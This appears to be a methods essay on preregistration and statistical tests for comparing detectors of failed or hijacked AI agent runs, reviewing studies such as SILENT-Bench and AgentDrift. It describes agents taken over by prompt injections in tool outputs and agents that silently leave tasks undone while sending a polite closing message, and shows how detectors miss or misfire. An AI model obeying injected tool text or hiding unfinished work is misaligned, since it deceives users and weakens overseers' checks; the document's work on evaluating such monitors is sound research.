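In a registered report, researchers submit their plan to a journal, reviewers may ask for changes, and the journal then promises to publish the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this reduces publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. Reviewers can also catch a flaw before anyone pays for the runs. The disadvantage is that each plan needs qualified reviewers, while ordinary preregistration needs only someone to record the date. In 2021,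 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, tried the format in 2020 and 2021.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Medical researchers adopted registration long before psychologists did, partly because drug developers had incentives to hide side effects and failed trials. The World Medical Association's ethical code requires researchers to register every clinical study before recruiting the first subject. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry launched in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries.

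In psychology, the push for preregistration came from failed replications. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replicated effects were about half as large. Flexible analysis could produce such a gap, but so could journals that mostly publish significant results, even if every author followed a preregistered plan.

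Vaccaro also reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. But one of the comparisons she cites, by van den Akker and colleagues in 2024, matched preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and found neither difference. None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Hofman and colleagues point out that careful researchers may be the ones who choose to register, so their results might differ even if they hadn't registered.

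A registration also does little if nobody reads it. In one paper, Protzko and colleagues credited rigorous methods, including preregistration, with high replication rates in psychology, and said they had preregistered all their analyses. According to a critique that Collins quotes in *the preregistration halo*, the plan never mentioned the analysis behind the paper's main claim, and the reviewers apparently didn't check. In March 2024, the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog looked for a registration of the paper's causal claims and couldn't find one. The journal retracted the paper later that year.

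### Cheap experiments and open code

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models in place of people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them as arguing that preregistration is useful because of high costs, and that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, it is "hard to see what the benefit would be".

Horton and colleagues' position makes more sense given that they treat these simulations as a form of theory, which suggests ideas that researchers must then test on people. A false lead therefore wastes one follow-up study. Instead of following a fixed plan, they vary the experiment widely and publish the code. In one simulation, GPT-4 took on political personas and rated how fair it was for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated this in ten languages and with ten new scenarios,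 then with ten more that GPT-4 wrote to produce different answers. Right-leaning personas still generally found the increases fairer. They report one exception in the translations, where the "liberal" persona was slightly more accepting of the increases than the "moderate" one.

Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because they let researchers search for a result without leaving a record. At $1 and 30 seconds each, her 1,215 experiments would cost $1,215 and take about ten hours. She compares this with meta-analysis, which combines published studies. Researchers can redo a meta-analysis at almost no cost, yet medical researchers widely endorse registering it in advance, because the choice of studies and outcomes can change the answer.

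Vaccaro's reply succeeds for claims about agents themselves, because no later experiment on people will correct a false one. For simulations that only generate ideas, Horton and colleagues are right that a plan adds little, and Vaccaro doesn't require one for exploratory work. Many agent evaluations also cost more than $1. At the average of $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid, one attempt at each of 500 tasks would cost about $900. This expense discourages some repetition, but moving a threshold or dropping stored runs is still free.

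A related objection is that open code already lets anyone check a computational study. Vaccaro convincingly replies that published code reproduces only the version the researchers kept, not the prompts and models they tried and abandoned, unless they publish the full development history. Outsiders could run variants themselves, but she doubts that busy reviewers will, and they may not be able to because models can become unavailable. Horton and colleagues had to redo their experiments with newer models because the versions of GPT-3 used in their first draft are now deprecated. Such reruns provide valuable evidence about whether a result generalises, but they can't show how the researchers originally arrived at it.

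### Registering after the results are known

A dated preregistration doesn't prove that the researchers hadn't already run the study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents this problem in a debate between two invented philosophers. The sceptic imagines Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain injuries. He could examine one soldier and register a hypothesis before examining the other nine, but he could also examine all ten, register what he saw and then "test" it on the same soldiers. The defender proposes registering before data collection, but much NLP research uses datasets that researchers already have.

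Agent researchers can draw a clearer line, because each study produces new runs even when the tasks are old. But a new run may add little information. If a team tries a detector at temperature 0 on 240 recorded runs, registers a plan and then repeats the evaluation, it will get nearly the same result, so it risks almost nothing by registering. A psychologist who has run a pilot still has to recruit new participants, who may answer differently. Testing the detector on new cases makes its result uncertain again too. In the invented study, new cases also keep the discarded prompts from biasing the test of the final one, as any held-out set would, though the result still applies only to that final prompt.

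Vaccaro's remedy is for researchers to disclose their pilot history and state that data collection hasn't begun. She acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie about both, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. Carro and colleagues rely on outside feedback. If a reviewer demands even a small change to the plan, results from the old version no longer match the revised one. That works well in medicine, where researchers can't easily repeat a trial, but less well for an agent experiment that takes an afternoon to repeat.

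Private registration also lets a team register twenty hypotheses separately and reveal only one that came out significant. With that many tests, at least one probably will by chance. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that no procedure can prevent this kind of fraud and that researchers have to trust each other at some point. The replies therefore depend on trust unless someone else controls the evidence, for example by holding the sealed cases and running the registered system on them once.

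### Objections about method and discovery

Some critics say that preregistration favours significance tests over estimation and prediction. Vaccaro replies convincingly that researchers can register anything they plan to calculate. Researchers who use the form by Hofman and colleagues fill in a metric and a baseline, and the form doesn't mention p-values. The team in the invented study could register a plan to estimate the difference in recall with a 95% interval and drop the significance test.

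Any one specification is also arbitrary. A result for one prompt and one model is weak evidence about others, however early the team wrote its plan. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications with a rule for combining their results. For example, the detector team could test both versions of the prompt with three models and claim an improvement only if B does better with all three. This works, but it requires three times as many runs, and the conclusion extends only to the models on the list, which someone still has to choose.

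The worry about discovery is harder to answer. Søgaard and colleagues mention a study which found that knowledge in a multilingual language model transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have predicted all the patterns they found. Vaccaro replies that a plan allows exploration and only forbids presenting it as a test, and that a surprising finding becomes more credible if a preregistered follow-up confirms it. This describes the rules correctly, but if reviewers come to treat registration as a mark of quality, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. In the dialogue, the defender welcomes that shift. Neither side offers data on whether this shift happens in AI research.

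Søgaard and colleagues describe other ways registration could backfire. Researchers who have publicly predicted a result may become more determined to defend it, which could encourage p-hacking. They may also rush to register an idea to claim it, discouraging others from working on it. Keeping plans private solves the second problem but makes it easier to hide failed plans. A registry that published every plan after a fixed delay would limit both the rush to claim ideas and the hiding of failed plans.

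They propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory studies where a false positive could do serious harm, such as work on legal or medical decision support. Researchers who abandon their plan could relabel the study as exploratory. They argue that mistakes elsewhere mostly waste computing power and working hours, and that other researchers correct them quickly. By this standard, a company choosing a detector to block attacks on its agents would need a plan, but a developer comparing prompts for a prototype would not.

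## How to test whether one detector is better than another

A team that preregisters a comparison between detectors has to name its statistical test, and the choice can determine whether a result counts as significant. Suppose detectors A and B judge the same 100 frozen cases, each a recorded run of a different task.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 60 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 16 |

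A scores 78% and B scores 66%. A may be the better detector, or these 100 cases may happen to suit it.

### Counting only the disagreements

On 76 of the cases, the detectors are both right or both wrong. Those cases add equally to both scores, so A's whole lead comes from the 24 cases on which they disagree. The exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only these 24. If the detectors were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 24 fair tosses split 18 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction:

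$$p=2\sum_{k=18}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{24}=\frac{2\times190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216}\approx0.023.$$

At the 0.05 level, A is significantly better.

It is a common mistake to compare 78 out of 100 with 66 out of 100 as if each detector had judged its own set of cases. The usual test for two separate samples starts from the combined success rate of 72%, which gives the difference a standard error of

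$$\sqrt{0.72\times0.28\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)}\approx0.063.$$

A's lead is 1.89 standard errors, so p ≈ 0.059 and the result is no longer significant.

The unpaired test ignores the fact that both detectors were scored on the same cases. If they had these accuracies and made independent errors, they would disagree on about 41 of 100 cases. They disagree on only 24 because some cases are easy for both and others are hard for both. An easy set of cases raises both scores without changing the difference. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 6.3 points to 4.7, and gives a 95% interval for A's lead of about 3 to 21 points.

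The plan should name the exact version of the test, because a popular approximation gives p = 0.014 for the same table. The test also works for recall, as in the invented plan, and for the false-positive rate, using only the good runs. It doesn't work for precision, because each detector's precision depends on the runs it flags, and A and B flag different runs.

### Comparing two AUROCs

AUROC depends on how a detector ranks the runs, so counting right and wrong answers doesn't help compare two AUROCs. When both are measured on the same cases, the standard test is the one Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988.

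Suppose 40 of the 100 runs are bad and 60 are good. For each bad run, the test computes the share of good runs that score lower, counting ties as half. One bad run might outscore 54 of the 60 good runs under detector A (0.90) and 42 under detector B (0.70). A detector's AUROC is the average of these shares over all 40 bad runs. The test also computes the share of bad runs that outscore each good run.

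Every run now has a share under A and a share under B, and the difference between them shows how much that run favours A. The standard error of the difference in AUROC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{bad}}^2}{40}+\frac{s_{\text{good}}^2}{60}},$$

where $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{good}}$ are the standard deviations of these differences among the bad and the good runs. If A has an AUROC of 0.86 and B has 0.80, and the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.15, the standard error is 0.037. The gap is 1.6 standard errors and p ≈ 0.11.

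Detector A could be significantly more accurate than detector B without having a significantly higher AUROC, for instance because B ranks runs nearly as well but has a badly placed threshold. A team that looked at both results before choosing its headline measure would have two chances of a false positive. The DeLong test for comparing AUROCs relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when there are only ten or so bad runs.

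### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap gives an interval for almost any measure, including precision. It imitates the drawing of new test sets by redrawing from the old one:

1. Draw 100 cases at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn case, take the results of both detectors.
3. Compute the difference between the detectors on this new set.
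4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For A and B, this also gives an interval of about 3 to 21 points. The second step makes the bootstrap paired. Drawing separate cases for each detector would lose the pairing and widen the interval.

Each round of the bootstrap must repeat every step that depends on the test cases. In Liu's comparison of prompt-injection detectors, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depended on about six harmless outputs. If the bootstrap kept that threshold fixed, the confidence interval would leave out the uncertainty in the threshold, which may be the larger part of the total uncertainty.

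### Repeated runs of one task

The methods so far assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 24 disagreements came from eight tasks, each run three times with the same outcome every time. A wins six tasks and B wins two. The test should then count eight coin tosses, not 24, and the p-value for a split of 6 to 2 is 2 × 37/256 ≈ 0.29.

Real runs of the same task often agree, but not always. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) accounts for this with a test that uses the task as the unit of analysis. The benchmark measures how well coding agents use what they learned earlier. Each task has three sessions, and the agent can normally solve the last only by using information from the first two, such as an arbitrary marker that a reviewer asked for. Singh compares ways of storing that information by running every task three times with each. The same statistics would apply to comparing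 detectors.

For task $t$, let $d_t$ be the number of runs that only the first system passes minus the number that only the second passes. The test statistic is the sum $D=\sum_t d_t$. If the systems were equally good, each $d_t$ would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The test computes $D$ for every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations in which $D$ is at least as far from zero as the observed value. A task that one system wins on all three runs counts for more than a task it wins on only one, but all three wins change sign together.

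Singh's first version of the benchmark had 22 tasks. In one comparison, 24 runs passed with a memory of organised notes but failed with a memory of free-form lessons, and only three did the reverse. The p-value depends heavily on the unit of analysis. The adjusted p-values use Holm's correction for five comparisons.

| Analysis | Unit | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled McNemar test | Run | 0.0002 |
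| Sign-flip test | Task, with its runs kept together | 0.037 |
| Majority test | Task, reduced to one winner | 0.195 |

The pooled test overstates the evidence because it treats three runs of one task as three separate tasks. The majority test is conservative because it ignores how clearly a system won each task. On these data alone, the sign-flip result is the most reasonable to report, and it is only just significant.

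Singh's second version has 60 tasks, including the original 22. The same comparison on this larger set came out at 32 runs to 19, with p = 0.28 by the sign-flip test. Singh had registered that test as the primary analysis for this version and had ruled out using a pooled result to overturn it.

A bootstrap also has to draw whole tasks and keep all the runs from each. One of Singh's memory systems passed 95 of 180 runs, or 53%, and bootstrapping by task gives an interval of 42% to 63%. Treating the runs as independent would give about 45% to 60%. The wider interval implies that the 180 runs provide about as much information as 86 independent runs.

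With only five tasks, the smallest possible p-value in the sign-flip test is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no number of runs could produce a significant result at the 0.05 level. The bootstrap has no such minimum, and its intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few tasks. If several tasks come from one template, the template should be the unit of analysis.

Results from several models on the same cases are also correlated. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, measured the tokens that three language models used to process the same code changes. In their pilot data, results for the same change had a correlation of 0.58, so the pooled rows held less than half as much information as the same number of independent rows. Simple pooling would have made a non-significant effect look significant, so they analysed each model separately.

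### Three corrections for several comparisons

Five detectors form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and a team tests every pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, if the tests were independent. They aren't, because each detector appears in four of them. In large samples, if the errors of every pair of detectors are equally correlated, the chance is about 29%, still far above the 5% for a single test.

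A team that built one of the five detectors may only want to compare its own with the other four. Suppose its detector scores higher than all four, with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. Each is below 0.05, but how many stay significant depends on which of the usual corrections for multiple comparisons the team uses.

**Bonferroni's correction** divides 0.05 by the number of tests and applies the result to every p-value.

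**Holm's correction** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, then 0.05. The procedure rejects the hypothesis of equality for each p-value that meets its threshold and stops at the first that doesn't.

**The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** also sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, but gives the one at rank $i$ a threshold of $0.05\times i/4$. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts that result and every result with a smaller p-value as significant.

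| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.040 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| **Results kept** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Under Holm, 0.030 fails against 0.025, so the procedure never gets to 0.040, even though 0.040 is below the last threshold.

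Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false positives in a family of tests to 5%. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easy to do by hand.

Holm's guarantee holds however the tests are related. Suppose there is no real difference in $m_0$ of the comparisons. Just before Holm's method produces its first false positive, all $m_0$ of these comparisons remain, so the threshold at that step is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their p-values to be $0.05/m_0$ or less. Each has at most a $0.05/m_0$ chance of being that small, so by the union bound the chance that any of them is that small is at most $m_0\times0.05/m_0=0.05$. The union bound doesn't require independence, so the guarantee applies even when detectors share cases and opponents.

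Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results kept. At a 5% level, a team that keeps twenty results should expect at most about one to be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. With four tests and arbitrary dependence, the rate could reach about 10%.

Holm's correction suits a claim that others will act on, such as "our detector beats the one you are using". In a search through forty types of failure for a few that deserve a follow-up study, one false positive among twenty findings does little harm, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a better fit.

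### Choosing the family

A correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests are grouped into a family, so the team has to choose the family before it sees any p-values. A sensible family contains every test that could, on its own, support the same claim with a significant result. For example, if the team would announce an improvement over any one of four rival detectors, all four comparisons belong in the family.

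Gullstrand Heander and colleagues divided their tests in this way. They asked whether agents spend more tokens reviewing and fixing poor code than good code, using 465 code changes and a quality score from 1 to 10. They filed their registration after some review agents had run but, by their account, before anyone had read the token counts. It sorts the tests into three groups:

- The main hypothesis is that higher quality goes with lower cost. It counts as supported only if the estimated effect has the right sign for all three language models and at least two of the three 95% intervals exclude zero.
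- Three further hypotheses link particular faults, such as duplicated code, to the cost of fixing. These form one family under Holm's correction.
- All other tests are exploratory and form one family under Benjamini-Hochberg.

The main hypothesis held for all three models. Each extra quality point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. Two of the three faults predicted the cost of fixing.

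Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not correct the main hypothesis for multiple tests, and they were right not to. If quality had no effect, each model would have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction. The expected number of such results among three models is 0.075, so the chance of two or more is at most half that, 3.75%, however closely the models' results are related. A rule that accepted success with any one model would have needed a correction.

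The same reasoning applies to the team with four rivals. If its plan contained only the claim that its detector beats all four, the team could make that claim without correcting for multiple comparisons, because all four p-values are below 0.05. If one of them had been 0.06, the team could not have claimed any win, not even the one with p = 0.004. Choosing between this rule and Holm's after seeing the p-values would undermine the protection against false positives that each provides.

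Splitting a family of tests can hide how many tests a team ran. Suppose the team puts p-values of 0.004 and 0.030 in a "commercial detectors" family, and 0.015 and 0.040 in an "open-source detectors" family. Holm's thresholds for two tests are 0.025 and 0.05, so all four results pass. Each family has its own 5% risk of a false positive, so the chance of at least one rises to nearly 10% if the families are independent. With ten comparisons in five such families, it could reach 23%. The split may make sense if readers would treat the two questions separately, but the paper should then report the total number of tests and not base its headline claim on whichever family produced significant results.

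Adding easy comparisons can also distort a Benjamini-Hochberg family. With two p-values of 0.030 and 0.20, the procedure finds neither significant. Suppose the team adds eight comparisons with trivial baselines, such as a detector that flags runs at random, and wins them all with tiny p-values. The 0.030 result now ranks ninth of ten, so its threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.045 and it passes. Holm's procedure avoids this problem because its threshold for that result is still 0.025 after the eight easy wins.

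A family can also shrink when planned comparisons cannot be completed. In a follow-up audit, Singh registered six comparisons between a memory system and no memory, but three systems failed technical checks before the evaluation. Singh kept those three in the family with a p-value of 1, so the smallest remaining p-value still had to meet the threshold of 0.05/6. The three available results would pass whether the family had six comparisons or three, but the rule is still worth registering because a team could otherwise find technical reasons to drop comparisons that were going badly.

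Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, show how much the number of tests in a family can matter. They studied ways of controlling which stored memories reach an agent and how the prompt presents them. In one experiment, two presentations of the same memories differed by 4 points on one measure, with p = 0.043. That was the smallest of nine p-values, so Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies it by nine, giving 0.39. As registered, they used Holm for some other families and reported uncorrected p-values elsewhere. This is transparent, but readers have to check which correction, if any, applies before comparing two p-values from the paper.

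### What a correction costs

Stricter thresholds also make real differences harder to detect. Suppose A really is better and has a 75% chance of winning each disagreement, which matches its observed lead of 12 points. With 24 disagreements among 100 cases, the table shows how many A must win to meet each threshold. The power is the chance that A wins at least that many.

| Comparison | Threshold | Split needed | Power | Average lead when significant (points) |
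|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 0.05 | 18 to 6 | 61% | 14.7 |
| Smallest of four p-values | 0.0125 | 19 to 5 | 42% | 16.0 |
| Smallest of ten p-values | 0.005 | 20 to 4 | 25% | 17.3 |

The example's 18 to 6 split passes as a single test but would fail if it gave the smallest p-value in a family of four tests. If one of the six disagreements in B's favour had gone to A instead, the split would be 19 to 5, which would pass with p = 0.007.

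The last column shows another form of the winner's curse. A's true lead is 12 points, but the significant results exaggerate it, and a stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. A team should report the interval for every comparison, including those that were not significant, so that readers don't see only the exaggerated results.

More cases help with both problems. If the detectors still disagree on 24% of cases, a single test needs about 120 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point lead, or about 175 if the threshold is corrected for four tests. Having the same chance of detecting a true lead of three points would take about 2,100 cases, even without the correction.

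For repeated runs, Singh calculated the power from the number of tasks, assuming that the tasks carry equal weight and that the two systems differ on each. If the better system wins 70% of the tasks, the power is 42% with 20 tasks and 84% with 60.

A team can also preserve power by making fewer comparisons. Comparing its own detector with four rivals takes four tests instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. The team can also rank the comparisons in its plan, test them in that order at 0.05, and stop at the first result that isn't significant. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5% without dividing the threshold, and in the example all four results would remain significant in any order. However, if the first comparison isn't significant, the team can't claim any of the others.

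### Showing that two detectors are about equal

Suppose the 24 disagreements had split 15 to 9. A would lead by 6 points with p = 0.31, and the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 16 points, so A could be much better or B slightly better. This result would be inconclusive, which is different from showing that the detectors perform equally well. Singh makes the same distinction for the study's main comparison, where the systems passed 95 and 89 of 180 runs with p = 0.52, and says that a claim of equivalence would need a new plan.

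In an equivalence test, the default assumption is that the detectors differ by enough to matter. The team first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, say 5 points. It then runs two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, one against the hypothesis that A is better by 5 points or more and one against the hypothesis that B is. If both hypotheses are rejected, the team concludes that the detectors are equivalent within the margin. No correction for multiple testing is needed because both tests have to succeed. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

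One hundred cases are too few to establish that the detectors are equivalent within 5 points. Even if the 24 disagreements split 12 to 12, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 8 points. At the same rate of disagreement, the team would need about 260 cases to establish equivalence even with an exact tie, and about 820 to have an 80% chance of establishing it when the detectors really are equal.

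Often a team only needs to show that one detector isn't much worse than another, for example when it wants to replace an expensive detector with a cheaper one. This calls for a non-inferiority test, which uses only one of the two one-sided tests. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, used a criterion of this kind for agents that see a selection of relevant tools instead of the full catalogue. The selection saved about 4,000 tokens, but agents could miss tools they needed, so Wang specified in advance how much recall could fall. The results met that criterion.

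The team has to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because almost any two detectors would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough. It also has to justify the margin it chooses. A margin of 5 points in recall would allow a replacement to miss one extra attack in twenty, which may be fine for a prototype but unacceptable for a system that handles payments.

A minimum effect size is useful for claims of improvement too, because with enough cases even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Liu and Ding registered that one of their memory filters had to reduce failures by at least 10 points without lowering accuracy on any task by more than 3. The filter reduced failures by only 8.8 points, although the p-value was about 4 × 10⁻¹², and it lowered accuracy on a personalisation task by 6 points. Liu and Ding reported that it had missed both criteria.

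### What no correction can repair

A correction for multiple comparisons adjusts only for the tests that the team enters into it. Suppose A's developers chose its threshold by trying many values on the 100 test cases, while B kept its default. If they had fixed the threshold on development cases instead, A might have been the only one right on 15 test cases and B on 8, a 7-point lead with p = 0.21. The search would then have added five points to the lead and made the result significant. Holm's correction can't adjust for this because the team never entered the discarded thresholds as comparisons.

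Unreported detectors cause the same problem. If the four p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040 were the smallest from ten comparisons, only the first would be significant under Holm's correction. With thirteen or more comparisons, none would be, since 0.05/13 is less than 0.004. A reader who sees four rivals in a table can't know about the others unless the plan or a complete log of runs lists them.

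Biased labels can do even more damage. When two detectors disagree about whether a run is bad, the label determines which one is scored as right. Suppose the people who labelled the runs had seen A's flags and wrongly followed them on six of A's 18 wins. The true split would be 12 to 12, with no difference between the detectors. A larger test set makes this worse, because the same bias over 1,000 cases would give a split of 180 to 60 and a p-value small enough to pass any standard correction. Random labelling errors do less harm, since they usually make a real difference look smaller.

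Checking for this kind of bias takes fairly little work. On cases where the detectors agree, a wrong label changes both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Only the labels on the 24 disagreements need rechecking, by someone who doesn't know which detector gave which answer.

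## Five detector studies examined in detail

Five detector studies from 2026 show how preregistration, held-out cases and statistical corrections work in practice. The studies report which choices were made late and what went wrong, so readers can see where each safeguard did and didn't help.

### Simple baselines belong in the plan

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents SILENT-Bench, a benchmark for detecting silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task undone, raises no error and closes with a polite message. The tasks come from TAU-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. The main test set has 660 runs by one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which succeeded in 64 of them.

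The detector learns only from the successful runs. At each step, it reads the model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes internally just before it acts. It measures how many standard deviations these numbers are from their average in successful runs, and uses the score of the most unusual step as the run's score. Before scoring a successful run, the researchers removed it from the reference set so that it wasn't compared partly with itself.

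The study fixed three tests in advance and applied Holm's correction to them. Two were DeLong tests, one comparing the activations with transcript length and the other comparing them with a text-embedding measure of how far a run's wording is from that of successful runs. The third was an equivalence test. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
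| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The activations outperformed both transcript length and the text embedding (p < 0.001). The paper says that the third test "rejects equivalence", but a standard equivalence test can only establish equivalence or fail to establish it.

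The three tests do not include the strongest simple baseline, the step count, which has an AUROC of 0.716. The activations score only 0.07 higher, about half their lead over transcript length. The published intervals suggest p ≈ 0.15 for this difference if the two scores' errors are independent, and p ≈ 0.05 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The two scores are almost equal on the airline tasks, so most of the difference comes from the retail tasks, where only 18 runs succeeded.

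A plan should name every simple baseline that a user might try, or commit the team to comparing its detector with the best of them. Choosing the best baseline by its score on the test cases would also inflate that baseline's score through the winner's curse. Naagarajan and Streif avoid this in a second task, where a method has to identify the step at which a run went wrong. They choose the best simple rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average the scores over many such splits.

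In this second task, a rule that always names the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail failures, while predictions from the activations were right 12% of the time. The rule succeeds because the researchers labelled most failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. They used this convention when no step could be shown to have put the goal out of reach, which was the case for all but 66 of the 596 failures in the main test set. The researchers also compared methods with simple position rules in 30 cases across several benchmarks. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only six methods were significantly better than the rule, all of them judges of mathematical solutions.

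Naagarajan and Streif lowered some of their scores by fixing a rule in advance. They had decided to score each run by its most unusual step, but this turned out to be the best method, or tied for the best, on only three of 13 datasets. On one set of maths problems, the activations scored 0.631 and the text embedding scored 0.669. Scoring by the last step alone would have raised the activations to 0.669 too. They kept the original rule because they had committed to it.

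Two things weaken the confirmatory result. The description of the statistical protocol gives no date, registry or hash, so readers have to trust that the three tests were chosen before the results were known. The text embedding's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In a smaller set of runs with GPT-4o as the customer, the text embedding scored 0.805 and the activations 0.781. With an open model as the customer and the agent's settings unchanged, the text embedding's score fell to 0.547. The main test set uses the open model, so the activations' large lead over the text embedding may not appear when other models play the customer.

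### Precision when attacks are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* begins with an audit of eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or other abnormal behaviour in agent runs. In test sets that mix bad runs with normal ones, 16% to 86% of the runs are bad. Only four evaluations report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, and none varies the share of bad runs. Six include no test on a second benchmark or data source. The researchers found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have missed others.

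The researchers then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 simulated runs in five domains, including banking and email. In some runs, a prompt injection in a tool's output takes over the agent. They set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked runs in the training data, and didn't adjust it on the test data. One detector, a logistic regression that uses tool names and simple features of the agent's behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. On the test runs, its recall was 0.771 and its false-positive rate was 0.192.

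The test set has 831 attacked runs and 825 harmless ones, and in that mixture about 80% of the detector's alarms are correct. Suppose instead that a company checks 1,000 sessions, of which 2% contain attacks. The detector catches 0.771 × 20 ≈ 15.4 of the 20 attacks and flags 0.192 × 980 ≈ 188.2 of the harmless sessions. Its precision is therefore

$$\frac{15.4}{15.4+188.2}\approx0.076,$$

or about twelve false alarms for every correct one. In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions contain attacks, a detector with recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ has a precision of

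$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

With the same detector and threshold, the attack rate changes the result as follows.

| Sessions with attacks | Correct alarms per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 1% | 8 | 190 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 192 | 0.4% |

For half the alarms to be correct at a 2% attack rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.2% to about 1.6%. This calculation assumes that only the attack rate changes, and that attacks and harmless sessions are of the same kinds as in the test set.

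The harmless runs may also differ in practice. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A plan with precision as its main outcome therefore needs to state both the attack rate and the mix of harmless runs.

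The same problem affects detectors of ordinary failures. Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals into a detector with a recall of 63% at a 10% false-positive rate. Its precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs a person reads first.

### Unseen tools and a second benchmark

The same AgentDrift detectors also depend on tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set that use a tool found in the training data. The researchers lowered coverage by hiding tool names at random and left the rest of the test runs unchanged.

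| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all tools known | False positives, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only, such as run length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detectors' ranking reverses completely somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the simplest detector could perform best even in a deployment where half the calls use new tools.

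The sequence detector has a special symbol for unknown tools, but no training run contained one, so the detector never learned to handle it. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with this symbol during training largely fixed the problem. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794. The change did not reduce performance when all tools were known.

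In a harder test, the researchers trained the detectors on four domains and tested them on the fifth, which shares no tools with the others. They repeated this for each domain and applied Holm's correction to the five results. The detector with tool names scored significantly below the behaviour-only detector in all five domains, and the sequence detector scored significantly below both.

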